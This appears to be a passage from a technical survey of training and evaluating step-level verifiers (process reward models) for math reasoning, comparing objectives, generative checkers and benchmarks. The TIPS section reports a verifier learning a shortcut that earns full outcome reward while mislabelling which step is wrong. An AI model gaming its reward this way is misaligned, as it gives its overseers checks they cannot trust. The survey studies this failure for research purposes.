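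The margin also changes the best score. For a single-step solution, ignoring the averaging factor, PQM without a margin reduces to cross-entropy. With a margin of ζ = 4, the best score for a step that is correct half the time is about 0.12 after the sigmoid. PQM scores are therefore too low to read as probabilities, and a cutoff of 0.5 would be very strict.

Li and Li's paper gives an example of a seven-step solution whose first error is at step 4. PQM scored the three correct steps between 0.42 and 0.49 and the wrong ones at 0.004 or less, so a cutoff of 0.5 would reject the solution at step 1. The cross-entropy verifier scored the correct steps at 0.85 or more and step 4 at 0.63. Any cutoff between 0.63 and 0.85 would locate the error exactly, although Li and Li present the cross-entropy verifier's scores as a failure to locate it.

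In best-of-128 on MATH500, PQM with a margin of ζ = 4 reached 44.6%, 39.0% and 47.8% with the three generators, between 2 and 8 points more than cross-entropy. The margin seems to account for much of this gain. When Li and Li set it to 0, in a run on slightly less data, accuracy was 36.4%, 28.0% and 46.6%, below cross-entropy for two of the three generators.

### Implicit rewards learned from outcomes

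Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, train on whole solutions and get step scores as a by-product. They start with two copies of a language model, keep one fixed as the reference, and train the other. The score of a solution is

r = β log (probability under the trained model / probability under the reference model)

where β is a constant, 0.05 in their experiments. The training labels only record whether the final answer is right. A language model's probability for a text is the product of its probabilities for the parts, so r is a sum over steps, and each step's share of the sum serves as its reward.

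Yuan and colleagues prove that the running total up to a step equals β log of the average of e^(r/β) over the reference model's continuations. This total lies between the mean and the maximum of r, which correspond to the soft and hard ways of labelling a step. The proof requires only that the continuations' probabilities sum to 1, so the identity holds for any two language models, trained or not. It guarantees that step scores are consistent with the solution's score, but the accuracy of both depends on the training.

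The same identity limits the scores. Before the first step the running total is 0, so e^(r/β) averages exactly 1 over the reference model's own solutions to any problem. Suppose the reference model solves a problem half the time. With β = 0.05, its correct solutions cannot all score above 0.035, which the sigmoid turns into 0.51. Cross-entropy is lowest when the sigmoid outputs for correct solutions are near 1, but the formula cannot produce such values for all of them. Implicit rewards can still rank solutions, but they are poor estimates of the probability that a solution is correct.

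Yuan and colleagues retrained a Math-Shepherd verifier on their own problems and solutions to compare it with their implicit verifier. Its best-of-N accuracy on MATH500, averaged over three generators and three values of N, was 47.8%. The implicit verifier reached 48.4% with cross-entropy and 50.4% with direct preference optimisation, which is the pairwise loss applied to whole solutions. The untrained model's own probabilities already achieved 45.8%, so the gains from training were modest. The implicit verifier's main advantage is that it needs less computation, since collecting rollout labels and training on them took about 39 times as much as training the cross-entropy version.

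### Conditional reward modelling

Conditional reward modelling (CRM) is the training objective that *Linking Process to Outcome* builds on its assumption that errors are permanent. The verifier outputs h(t), the probability that step t is the first error given that the earlier steps were sound. The score of the solution so far is the product of the terms 1 − h, called S. A solution with a right answer has the loss −log S. For a solution with a wrong answer whose first error is at step z, the loss is

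−log(1 − S) − log [h(z) × product of (1 − h(t)) over the steps before z]

CRM's loss is closer to cross-entropy than it looks. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* writes the usual training objective as the likelihood of the first error's position, which is step-level cross-entropy that stops at the first error. CRM's loss adds only the term −log(1 − S) to this objective.

The extra term lowers the scores. A first error at step 3 already implies that the solution contains an error, so the loss counts each wrong solution twice. For one-step solutions of which half are wrong, the loss is lowest when S is one third instead of one half. *Linking Process to Outcome* describes S as the probability of reaching the right answer, but minimising its loss gives a lower value.

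The CRM team retrained all the methods on the Math-Shepherd data. The table shows accuracy on MATH500. The beam search figures are the best over three beam widths, averaged over three runs.

| Training objective | Best-of-8 (3B verifier) | Best-of-128 (3B verifier) | Beam search, 100 samples (7B verifier) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.2% | 54.6% | 60.1% |
| PQM | 53.2% | 55.8% | 61.1% |
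| Implicit rewards | 52.4% | 53.0% | 52.6% |
| CRM | 53.0% | 56.6% | 64.1% |

In best-of-N, the objectives differ by a few points at most, and cross-entropy is ahead at N = 8. PQM's advantage over cross-entropy is much smaller here than the 8 points in Li and Li's best case. CRM leads more clearly in beam search, although it was level with PQM when the verifier was built on Llama 3.1. The training data may have hurt the results for implicit rewards, because the Math-Shepherd solutions came from other models, while Yuan and colleagues sampled solutions from the reference model itself.

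The team also pooled solutions to different problems and measured how well each verifier ranked correct solutions above incorrect ones, using the area under the precision–recall curve. On MATH500, CRM scored 0.801, cross-entropy 0.781 and PQM 0.776. On GSM-Plus, a set of altered grade-school problems, the scores were 0.850, 0.845 and 0.799, in the same order. PQM's low score on GSM-Plus is expected from a method that starts every problem at even odds.

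In these comparisons, CRM also multiplied the step scores, while the other methods took the minimum. One reinforcement learning experiment separates the effect of this choice from that of the training objective. When the generator was rewarded with the logarithm of the cross-entropy scores, the same form as CRM's reward, it reached 71.4% on MATH500, against 77.8% with CRM, so the training objective does seem to matter.

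Most of CRM's accuracy still comes from step labels. Without the term for the error's position, best-of-128 accuracy fell from 56.6% to 38.2%. With half of the step labels, CRM reached 55.0%, compared with 52.0% for cross-entropy.

### Reasoning state propagation

In September 2026, Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, dropped the assumption that errors are permanent. Their verifier outputs two probabilities for each step. The break probability b is the chance that the step spoils a valid solution, and the repair probability r is the chance that it fixes a flawed one. If p is the probability that the solution was valid before the step, then afterwards it is

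p × (1 − b) + (1 − p) × r

and p starts at 1. Take the solution about pens and notebooks, and suppose p is 0.95 after step 2. If the false sum in step 3 gets b = 0.9 and r = 0.1, p drops to 0.10. If the generator then writes "wait, 12 + 30 is 42", with b = 0.05 and r = 0.8, p recovers to about 0.82. With r fixed at 0 it would stay near 0.10, and the formula would be the same as CRM's product.

Gan and colleagues apply cross-entropy to p at every labelled step, and to the final p for solutions where they know only whether the answer is right. With step labels alone, the best p is again the expected label. An outcome label can also train the earlier steps, because the final p depends on all of them. Using outcome labels this way assumes that a right answer means the reasoning ended in a valid state, so the team used outcome data that another model had filtered.

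They trained verifiers on a fifth of PRM800K, with Qwen3-4B as the base model, and tested them on ProcessBench.

| Training | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, step labels | 56.6 |
| Cross-entropy, step labels and outcome labels | 61.5 |
| State propagation, step labels | 58.3 |
| State propagation, outcome labels | 56.2 |
| State propagation, both | 65.8 |

Simply adding outcome labels at the last step achieves more than half of the 9.2-point gain over plain cross-entropy. The strongest evidence that the outcome signal propagates to earlier steps is that the verifier scored 56.2 without any step labels, compared with 37.6 for a verifier that used the outcome as the label for every step. Stopping the outcome loss from training earlier steps lowered F1 by 4.0 points.

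Repair matters less on this benchmark, which only requires finding the first error. Setting r to 0 lowered performance by 1.3 points. Earlier states also have little influence on later ones in the trained model: at the median step, raising the previous p by 0.10 raises the next by only about 0.01. The score therefore depends mostly on how the verifier evaluates the current prefix, as it would with ordinary cross-entropy.

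### Choosing an objective

Cross-entropy is the best choice for training a verifier to output a probability. The labels should be soft rollout labels if the output is the probability of success, and human or carefully filtered labels if it is the probability that the step is correct. The training mix should resemble the solutions that the verifier will check. Quantile regression, which estimates a chosen percentile instead of the average, suits users who want a cautious figure. The experiments above measured accuracy, ranking or F1, so they don't show how well calibrated any of these verifiers were.

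When the score is used as a pass mark, cross-entropy is again a sensible default, with the cutoff tuned on labelled steps. State propagation looks better when there are many outcome labels but few step labels, though so far the evidence comes from one team. PQM can work with a tuned cutoff, but 0.5 is a poor choice. A pairwise loss on shared prefixes is the riskiest option because there may be no single cutoff that works across problems.

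The right loss for a **ranking** depends on what the user compares. The pairwise loss is enough for choosing between next steps from the same prefix. For beam search, the evidence on CRM is mixed. It beat cross-entropy in tests by the team that developed it, but when Gan and colleagues trained 4-billion-parameter verifiers on the same step and outcome labels, CRM reached 68% to 70% on MATH500, compared with 75% to 76% for cross-entropy and 76% to 80% for state propagation. In best-of-N, the gains from PQM and CRM vary with the generator and the number of samples.

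## Training a verifier that writes out its checks

A generative verifier learns like any language model, by predicting text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each training example contains a problem, a solution and a written check that ends in a verdict. The loss is the sum of −log p over the check's tokens, where p is the probability the model gave each one. Verdicts contribute very little to that sum. In one training set described below, the average check has 1,037 tokens and about eight verdicts, so roughly 99% of the terms come from the explanation.

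*Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini et al., 2024) introduced an early example, GenRM, which judges whole solutions. In its simplest form, the model reads a solution and learns to answer "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" with one token. The score is the probability of "Yes". With only two possible answers, the loss amounts to binary cross-entropy, so the score that minimizes it is again the average label.

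A second version of GenRM writes an explanation before it answers. The team had Gemini 1.0 Pro write the training explanations for grade-school problems and kept those that reached the right verdict. That filter is weak because a guess is right half the time, so the team also gave Gemini a reference solution to use as it wrote. When this verifier chose among Gemini's solutions, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 73% to 93.4%.

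### Reading a probability from a written check

Once the verifier has written its explanation, the probability of the verdict token carries little information. In the pens and notebooks example, the verdict on step 3 is almost certain to be "incorrect" if the explanation includes the right sum, 12 + 30 = 42, and almost certain to be "correct" if the verifier missed the error. *Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem with generative verifiers, whose scores cluster near 0 and 1. The paper's own verifier, ThinkPRM, writes its check and then answers "Is the solution correct?", and the score is P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)).

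Most of the uncertainty is in which explanation the model happens to write. The probability of passing a step is therefore a sum over all the checks c that it could write:

P(pass) = sum of P(c) × P(pass | c)

Developers sample several checks and average the verdict probabilities, or take the share of checks that pass the step. Suppose that seven of ten checks catch the wrong sum and give "correct" a probability of 0.01, while three miss it and give 0.99. A single check yields 0.01 or 0.99, depending on which one is sampled. The average is 0.30, and so is the share of passes. The standard error of either figure is about 0.14 with ten checks and about 0.08 with 32.

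GenRM scores a solution by averaging 32 checks. It gave 0.438, which is what 14 passes out of 32 would give, to a solution of a competition problem that contained an algebra slip. A scalar verifier gave the same solution 0.827.

A score of 0.30 estimates how often the same model would pass the step if it checked again. The proportion of such steps that are correct may not be 30%, and a verifier that misses the error in a step every time will give that step a score of 1. The score also depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is. When the temperature is near zero, the checks become almost identical and the score moves to 0 or 1, so a score that is calibrated at one temperature may not be calibrated at another.

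*Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* tested whether disagreement among checks can reveal mistaken verdicts. The judge, Qwen2-Math-72B-Instruct, was prompted but not fine-tuned, and it checked 1,152 steps from PRM800K, of which 129 were wrong. For each step, the researchers took the verdict from one low-temperature check. They then sampled ten checks at high temperature, averaged their verdict probabilities and computed the entropy of the result, which is highest when the average is 0.5.

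This entropy separated mistaken verdicts from right ones with an AUROC of 0.680. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen mistaken verdict gets a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing gives 0.5. Asking the model how likely its own verdict was to be true gave 0.329, which is worse than guessing. Disagreement between explanations predicted mistakes almost as well as total uncertainty did. Counting verdicts without using token probabilities worked slightly less well, perhaps because ten votes are a coarse measure.

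An AUROC of 0.680 is enough to flag some steps for a second look, but many confident mistakes remain. AUROC measures only ranking, and the study did not test calibration.

Writing out the check also changed how strict the judge was. Without an explanation, its accuracy was 83.8% and its F1 on wrong steps was 0.352. With one, accuracy fell to 77.4% but F1 rose to 0.400. These averages imply that the false acceptance rate dropped from about 61% to 33%, while the false rejection rate doubled from about 11% to 21%. (A judge that passed every step would have scored 88.9% on accuracy, so accuracy is a poor guide here.)

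### Imitating filtered checks

Khalifa and colleagues built ThinkPRM from models that had already learned to reason at length. Without further training, these models often failed as verifiers. Changing a few words in the prompt could change F1 by 3 to 4 points. Many outputs had no usable verdict because the model got stuck in a loop, reached the output limit, or solved the problem itself instead of checking the solution.

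To get better examples, the team had QwQ-32B-Preview check solutions from PRM800K. The team kept a check only if it was readable in format, was at most 4,096 tokens long and matched the human label on every step. The final set had 1,000 checks covering about 8,000 step labels, around 1% of PRM800K. About half of the solutions were wrong, but 92.3% of the step labels were "correct". Fine-tuning a 14-billion-parameter model on this set took 1.5 hours on one GPU.

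ThinkPRM beat a scalar verifier built on the same base model and trained on all of PRM800K by up to 8 points of F1. Part of its gain over the untrained model must come from learning to finish and give a verdict, since unusable outputs became much rarer for most of the models. In best-of-N selection, it also beat the scalar verifier by 8 points on physics and 4.5 on programming, though neither verifier was trained on either subject. The physics set has only 86 questions, so the 8-point gap is about seven questions.

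When the team selected checks by whether the last verdict agreed with the final answer, instead of by the human step labels, it kept 128,000 checks rather than 65,000, but the resulting verifier was substantially worse. Filtering by outcome keeps checks that reach the right verdict for the wrong reason, and the model learns to imitate them.

ThinkPRM has another weakness, which Khalifa and colleagues call step label interference. After rejecting one step, the model is more likely to reject the next ones, so one false rejection can lead to others later in the solution.

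*GenPRM* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used no human labels. It estimated the probability of success before and after each step using 32 to 128 rollouts, and labelled the step positive if the probability after it was at least 0.8 times the probability before it. Under this rule, a wrong step that lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.40 is negative, although standard hard labelling would mark it positive. A valid step on a hard problem that lowers the probability from 0.10 to 0.09 is still positive.

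QwQ-32B then wrote an explanation for every step and a short program to test it. The team ran the program and added its output to the check. They removed examples where QwQ's verdicts disagreed with the rollout labels, which cut about 51% of the data and left 23,000 examples. Training on ordinary hard labels gave an F1 of 73.2 on ProcessBench, and the 0.8 rule gave 75.2. A threshold of 1.0, which rejects any step that lowers the estimated chance of success, gave 72.3.

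Zhao and colleagues also trained a model of the same size on the same labels to answer yes or no without an explanation. It scored 60.0, 15 points below the model that writes out its check. Averaging eight written checks raised the latter's score to 80.5. Most of the gain came from the verbal reasoning, since a version trained and run without programs reached 78.8 with eight checks.

Written explanations do not always help this much. Rahman and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on about 63,000 checks, training one version to write only verdicts and another to explain each verdict. With their best labels, the version that explained its verdicts scored about 2 points lower. This is probably because Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct is an ordinary instruction-tuned model that had to learn how to check from the examples, whereas GenPRM started from models that had already learned long reasoning from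 DeepSeek-R1.

### Rewarding only the verdict on the outcome

In reinforcement learning, the verifier writes its own checks and learns from the rewards it receives for them. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, September 2026) introduces TIPS, a method that uses reinforcement learning to train a process verifier without step labels. The model reads a solution, reasons about it, labels each step 1 or 0, and then states whether the answer is right. The reward is 1 if that verdict is correct and 0 otherwise, so the step labels are not rewarded directly.

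The training algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of checks for the same solution and subtracts the group's average reward from each check's reward to get that check's advantage. If three of eight checks get the outcome right, the average reward is 0.375, so those three have an advantage of +0.625 and the other five have −0.375. GRPO applies a check's advantage to every token in it, including the reasoning and the step labels, and makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely. If all eight checks get the outcome right, or all get it wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that solution.

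This seems to conflict with ThinkPRM's poor results from outcome filtering. Repetition may explain the difference. Suppose that 20% of a model's checks inspect the steps and get the outcome right 90% of the time, while the rest are guesses that are right half the time. Filtering once by outcome raises the share of real inspections from 20% to 31%. If the model learns from the remaining checks, writes new ones and filters again, the share reaches 89% after six rounds. GRPO's updates differ in detail, but they also repeatedly apply the same weak preference for real inspections.

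Fan and colleagues support the idea with a bound from information theory. Let Z be the written reasoning, Y the true step labels, D the true outcome, and R what the model has computed internally before it starts to write. If the model's error rate on the outcome is e, then

I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H(e) − H(D | Y, R)

The left side is the information, in bits, that the reasoning adds about the step labels. The terms on the right are:

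- H(D | R), how uncertain the outcome still is before the model writes anything. It is small if the model can tell at a glance whether the answer is right.
- H(e), the uncertainty of a yes-or-no event with probability e. It is small if the final verdicts are accurate.
- H(D | Y, R), how uncertain the outcome remains even for someone who knows which steps are correct. In mathematics it is usually close to zero.

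Suppose the two outcomes are equally likely before the reasoning starts, so the uncertainty is 1 bit. With an error rate of 10%, the second term is 0.47, and if the third is 0.1, the reasoning must carry at least 0.43 bits about the steps. If a first glance had already reduced the uncertainty to 0.4 bits, the right side would be negative and the bound would not guarantee that the reasoning carries any information about the steps.

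The bound does not require the reasoning to locate the error. A verifier that wrote only whether the solution was wrong, and was always right, would satisfy the bound exactly, because in mathematics knowing the outcome already tells you whether some step is wrong. Finding the first error among ten equally likely steps takes another 3.3 bits, and the right side of the bound can never exceed 1 bit. The bound explains why an outcome reward could encourage the model to check steps, but experiments are needed to show whether the model learns to locate errors.

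In the main experiment, Fan and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen3-4B, one tuned to follow instructions and one tuned to reason at length. Each was trained in a single pass over 3,200 solutions to problems from the MATH training set. The table also includes scalar verifiers that they trained for comparison. One used SCAN's rollout labels, and the others learned step scores from outcomes, either as implicit rewards or with a related method called AutoPSV.

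| Verifier, all based on Qwen3-4B | Training labels | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruct model, prompted only | none | 63.8 |
| Instruct model with TIPS | 3,200 outcomes | 77.7 |
| Thinking model, prompted only | none | 60.3 |
| Thinking model with TIPS | 3,200 outcomes | 85.2 |
| SCAN | rollouts | 61.7 |
| AutoPSV | 3,200 outcomes | 28.6 |
| AutoPSV | 197,000 outcomes | 45.3 |
| Implicit rewards | 3,200 outcomes | 26.7 |
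| Implicit rewards | 197,000 outcomes | 41.5 |

The gains of 13.9 and 24.9 points are large for so little data. For comparison, Fan and colleagues list ThinkPRM-14B at 59.1 and GenPRM-32B at 77.6. However, the gap between TIPS and the scalar verifiers overstates what TIPS adds, because the untrained instruct model already beats all the scalar verifiers when prompted to write out its checks.

The team tested whether the verifier had improved only because it had become better at mathematics. Ordinary reinforcement learning on solving problems left the instruct model's F1 at 62.8, about where it began. TIPS left the model's accuracy on AIME 2026 unchanged at 53.3% and lowered it on another contest, so the improvement seems specific to checking.

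In another experiment, the instruct model had to output its labels without any reasoning. It started at an F1 of 47.5 and gained only 0.7 points from training, compared with 13.9 with reasoning. Its accuracy on outcomes fell by 5.6 points. Fan and colleagues conclude that the reasoning is essential, but the label-only outputs had almost no randomness, so the checks in a group were nearly identical and rarely differed in reward. The result may reflect this lack of variety as much as a need for reasoning.

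Two annotators also read the trained instruct model's output on 60 solutions. It located the first error in 47, and in 38 of those it explained the error correctly. For the other nine, the step label was right but the explanation was not. (Better error location also did little for choosing answers. In best-of-8, the thinking model's average accuracy rose only from 72.8% to 73.3%.)

### How the outcome reward can fail

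TIPS did not work reliably with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model's accuracy on outcomes kept improving, but its F1 on ProcessBench peaked early and then fell. A version of the model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs improved on both measures and then levelled off.

Fan and colleagues think the weaker model found a shortcut, learning to predict that a solution is wrong without properly checking where. In the worked example, a verifier could calculate the change, get 8 dollars rather than the solution's 7, and mark the outcome wrong. It would still earn the full reward if it labeled step 4 as the error instead of step 3. GRPO would also make that incorrect step label more likely, because every token in the check shares the same advantage.

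The team's rule is to stop training when accuracy on outcomes levels off and the checks start to get shorter, which requires no step labels. The team says this helped limit the damage in its experiments. Shorter checks are a plausible sign that the model has stopped going through the steps, but a model could also learn a shortcut without writing less. A small set of labelled steps would be a more direct safeguard.

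Gains were smaller on AgentProcessBench, where the task is to find the first bad step in the work of software agents that search, call tools and talk to users. Across three models, average accuracy rose from 42.5% to 45.0%, from 43.7% to 49.1% and from 41.5% to 46.0%. The third term of the bound may explain why the gains were smaller. An agent may fail because it never took a necessary action, gathered too little evidence or explored unproductively, and these problems may not appear as a clearly invalid step. In such cases, knowing that the task failed gives little information about which step to blame.

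### Rewards for judging the steps

Before TIPS, *RL Tango* (2025) had used nearly the same outcome reward to teach a verifier to check steps, training the verifier and a generator together. *StepWiser* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) and *OPV* (Wu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) instead rewarded the step verdicts themselves.

| Verifier | Labels | Reward for a check |
|---|---|---|
| RL Tango | right or wrong final answer | 1 if the verdict on the answer is right, plus credit for format |
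| TIPS | right or wrong final answer | 1 if the verdict on the answer is right |
| StepWiser | rollout label for each step | 1 if the verdict on the step matches |
| OPV | first error, marked by experts | −1 if wrong about whether there is an error, otherwise λ^d, where d is the distance from the right position |

In RL Tango, the generator's early solutions were mostly wrong, and the verifier soon learned to answer "incorrect" every time. The team fixed this by giving more weight to whichever kind of solution was rarer. Xiong and colleagues had the opposite problem. When 56.5% of their labels were positive instead of 50%, the verifier passed too many steps, and its F1 fell from 60.5 to 47.9. Reinforcement learning can apparently turn a modest label imbalance into a strong bias, so balancing the labels is important.

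StepWiser's best 7-billion-parameter verifier scored 61.9, compared with 39.7 for a scalar verifier trained on the same kind of labels and 43.9 for RL Tango's verifier. Xiong and colleagues credit the step-level reward for the lead over RL Tango. TIPS has since scored 85.2 without a step-level reward, but it started from a newer model that was already good at long reasoning, so the starting model may matter more than the kind of reward.

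StepWiser is also relevant to the label-only experiment with TIPS. A version trained with reinforcement learning to give its verdict without any explanation scored 47.9, compared with 35.7 for the scalar baseline and 60.5 for the full version. Reasoning therefore helps a lot, but a verifier can learn something without it when each step has its own reward. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, imitating filtered checks gave only 23.1, below the scalar baseline of 24.1. ThinkPRM and GenPRM did much better with imitation, again starting from models that had already learned to reason at length.

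OPV gives the verifier partial credit for naming a step near the first error. If the first error is at step 3 and λ is 0.5, naming step 3 earns 1, step 4 earns 0.5, step 1 earns 0.25 and "no error" earns −1. Partial credit lets the verifier learn from hard solutions where it seldom finds the exact step.

The OPV reward also slightly favours passing a solution when an error is hard to locate. Let w be the chance that a solution is wrong, and g the average credit for locating the error if it is. Rejecting the solution earns wg − (1 − w) on average, and passing it earns (1 − w) − w, so rejecting has the higher expected reward only if w is above 2/(3 + g). This threshold is 50% if the verifier always finds the exact step, but 57% if g is 0.5. Wu and colleagues trained OPV on expert labels, using both this reward and filtered checks. On their own benchmark, its F1 for finding the exact step rose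 from 71.1 to 74.7.

Giving a reward of 1 when the verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise also makes the verifier's share of passes unreliable as a probability that a step is correct. Suppose the verifier cannot tell a group of steps apart, and 70% of them are correct. Its verdicts match the labels 58% of the time if it passes the steps 70% of the time, and 70% of the time if it always passes them. The reward therefore pushes the share of passes towards 1, whereas cross-entropy would have favoured a score of 0.7.

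Xiong and colleagues saw something like this in training. Their 7-billion-parameter verifier lost its randomness so fast that all four sampled verdicts on a step were the same, and learning stalled after about 200 updates until they changed the algorithm to preserve more variety. Majority voting over eight checks then added only 1.3 to 2.2 points. They suggest that voting helps little when verdicts are binary, but GenPRM's verdicts are also binary, and averaging eight of its checks added 5.3 points. Lost variety seems the better explanation, though the two verifiers differ in other ways. After this kind of training, nine passes out of ten may mean only that the verifier has become consistent. A developer would need labelled steps to find out how often steps with that score are correct.

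## Measuring whether errors are found

Researchers test a verifier on solutions whose errors they already know. The test result depends on where the errors came from, who labelled them and what counts as finding one.

### ProcessBench and its F1 score

*ProcessBench* contains 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems, 400 from GSM8K and 1,000 each from MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH contain very hard problems, many from olympiads. Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote the solutions. These models split their work into steps differently, so another model redrew the step boundaries.

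For each solution, a verifier must name the first wrong step or answer that there is none. Annotators with doctoral-level training in mathematics created the labels by doing the same task with a reference solution at hand. Three annotators labelled each solution, and up to two more joined if the first three disagreed. The team discarded solutions on which no three annotators agreed, about 30% of the total.

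The benchmark leaves out steps after the first error because their labels are debatable, as with step 4 in the pens and notebooks example. It therefore can't measure how a verifier scores those steps, which matters if the scores are used as rewards.

On a wrong solution, the verifier gets credit only for naming the exact step. The ProcessBench F1 is

F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

where a is the share of wrong solutions in which the verifier names the right step, and b is the share of correct solutions that it passes. Suppose it locates the error in 113 of the 207 wrong GSM8K solutions (54.6%) and passes 186 of the 193 correct ones (96.4%). Its F1 is 2 × 54.6 × 96.4 / 151.0, or 69.7.

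Swapping the two rates leaves F1 at 69.7, although the verifier would then reject almost half of the correct solutions instead of missing almost half of the errors. A verifier that passes everything scores 0 because a = 0, and one that rejects everything also scores 0. F1 therefore penalises an extreme lean in either direction, but a reader needs both rates to see which way a verifier leans.

Ordinary F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. If "correct" is the positive class, precision is the share of passed solutions that are correct, and recall is the share of correct solutions that pass. A verifier that passes everything has perfect recall, so its ordinary F1 is 67 if half of the solutions are correct and 95 if 90% are. ProcessBench F1 replaces precision with accuracy on wrong solutions, so it would be 0 in both cases and doesn't depend on the share of solutions that are correct.

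### Planted errors and the lean towards passing

To build *PRMBench*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite correct solutions from PRM800K to contain errors of eight types, including contradicting a known fact, contradicting another step, leaving out a necessary condition and reasoning in a circle. A ninth category consists of correct alternative solutions. The benchmark has 6,216 solutions, with labels for all 83,456 of their steps. Volunteers checked a tenth of the solutions and judged over 92% of the changes to be correct and reasonable.

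The table shows how four models did on individual steps. The last column is the harmonic mean of the two accuracies, as in ProcessBench F1.

| Model | Correct steps passed | Wrong steps failed | PRMScore | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasonEval-7B (trained verifier) | 95.5% | 21.2% | 60.0 | 34.7 |
| RLHFlow-DeepSeek-8B (trained verifier) | 95.0% | 13.0% | 54.2 | 22.9 |
| GPT-4o (prompted) | 82.9% | 58.2% | 66.8 | 68.4 |
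| Gemini 2.0 thinking model (prompted) | 89.0% | 49.8% | 68.8 | 63.9 |

The two trained verifiers passed at least 95% of the correct steps but caught only about 17% of the wrong ones on average. Song and colleagues conclude that process verifiers are often biased towards passing steps. The prompted models have the same bias, but it is weaker.

PRMScore, the benchmark's own measure, partly hides this bias. It is a weighted average of the ordinary F1 scores for correct steps and wrong steps. With equal weights, a verifier that passed every step would still score about 46, because about 84% of the steps are correct. The choice of measure also changes the ranking, since Gemini scores higher than GPT-4o on PRMScore but lower on the harmonic mean.

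Some of the apparent leniency comes from the definition of an error. PRMBench counts a redundant step as wrong even if it is valid, and a verifier that judges only correctness should pass it. Redundant and circular steps make up a little over a quarter of the planted errors. Even if the two trained verifiers had passed all of these steps, they would have caught only about 23% of the remaining errors, so the definition can't explain most of the bias.

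Some verifiers lean towards failing steps. *Socratic-PRMBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested verifiers on 2,995 flawed solutions covering 20 types of planted error. GPT-4o planted the errors and Gemini 2.5 Pro filtered the results. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B passed 90.8% of correct steps and failed 42.9% of wrong ones, whereas Skywork-PRM-7B passed 22.7% of correct steps and failed 93.0% of wrong ones.

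Skywork's verifier was also strict on PRMBench, where it passed 30.1% of correct steps. But its PRMScore was 36.2 in that comparison and 65.1 in the benchmark's main results, so its settings may have differed between the two. Li and colleagues ran their trained verifiers with the PRMBench team's software, so the same unsuitable cutoff could have affected both tests. On ProcessBench, which offers some separate evidence, Skywork-PRM-7B passed 82.9% of correct GSM8K solutions but 41.9% of correct Omni-MATH solutions, so its strictness depends on the problems.

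### The position of the error

Song and colleagues found that Math-Shepherd's verifier and ReasonEval-7B caught planted errors more often when the errors came later in a solution. Commercial language models did about equally well at every position. Math-Shepherd's training labels may partly explain its result. A completer may have more chances to repair an early mistake, so more early mistakes would get positive labels.

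Tests that require a verifier to find the first error also have an opposite effect, because wrongly rejecting an earlier correct step lowers its score. To get credit for an error at step 8, a verifier must pass seven correct steps. If it passes each correct step with 95% probability, independently of the others, it would reach step 8 only 70% of the time. It would also pass 77% of correct five-step solutions but only 63% of correct nine-step ones. Correct solutions in ProcessBench average 5.1 steps on GSM8K and 8.7 on OlympiadBench, so length alone could explain part of the drop in scores on harder problems.

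Li and colleagues compared predicted error positions with the true ones. The predictions of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and o3-mini were shifted towards later steps. Math-Shepherd's were shifted towards the start, which suggests that it rejects sound early steps. Models were also worse at finding errors in restating the problem, dividing it into parts or gathering facts than at finding errors in deductions. Li and colleagues suggest that training data contains too few examples of the first three kinds of reasoning. Position could explain the difference equally well, because the first error comes at step 1.5 on average when it is in the restatement and at step 5.4 when it is in a deduction.

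An error can also go unnoticed until a later step depends on it. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the first step a verifier rejects may only be where the error becomes visible. The paper's method, PRO, also checks whether each step can support the next one, then works back to the likely origin. With Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the GSM8K part of ProcessBench, PRO located 68.1% of first errors, compared with 45.9% when the model read the whole solution once. GoV, an existing method that checks blocks of steps in order, also located 68.1%. PRO did better than GoV on long chains of additions, scoring 56.5% against 46.6% on the longest with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, but GoV was slightly ahead on the shortest.

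### Recent competition problems

*Hard2Verify* uses 80 problems from recent competitions, including the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 200 solutions, mostly to open-ended problems such as proofs. Fifty-two annotators, most with graduate degrees in mathematics or related fields, labelled all 1,860 steps. Each solution then went through three rounds of review.

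Annotators fail a step if it lacks sufficient justification, or if it builds on an earlier error, even when its own reasoning is sound. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro proved an equality at a single point and treated it as holding everywhere. Annotators rejected the step, but Seed-OSS-36B, an open model from ByteDance, passed it.

*Hard2Verify* scores verifiers on three tasks: judging each step, judging the whole solution and finding the first error. A solution counts as correct only if every step is correct. The score for each task, called balanced F1, is the same harmonic mean that ProcessBench uses.

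| Model | Correct steps passed | Wrong steps failed | First-error F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (prompted) | 94.4% | 78.7% | 69.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B (prompted) | 94.5% | 61.7% | 60.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (prompted) | 88.1% | 78.6% | 52.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B (trained verifier) | 89.5% | 22.1% | 37.3 |
| GPT-4.1 (prompted) | 98.2% | 14.1% | 21.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct (prompted) | 96.8% | 15.3% | 16.4 |
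| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct (prompted) | 98.4% | 10.1% | 2.5 |

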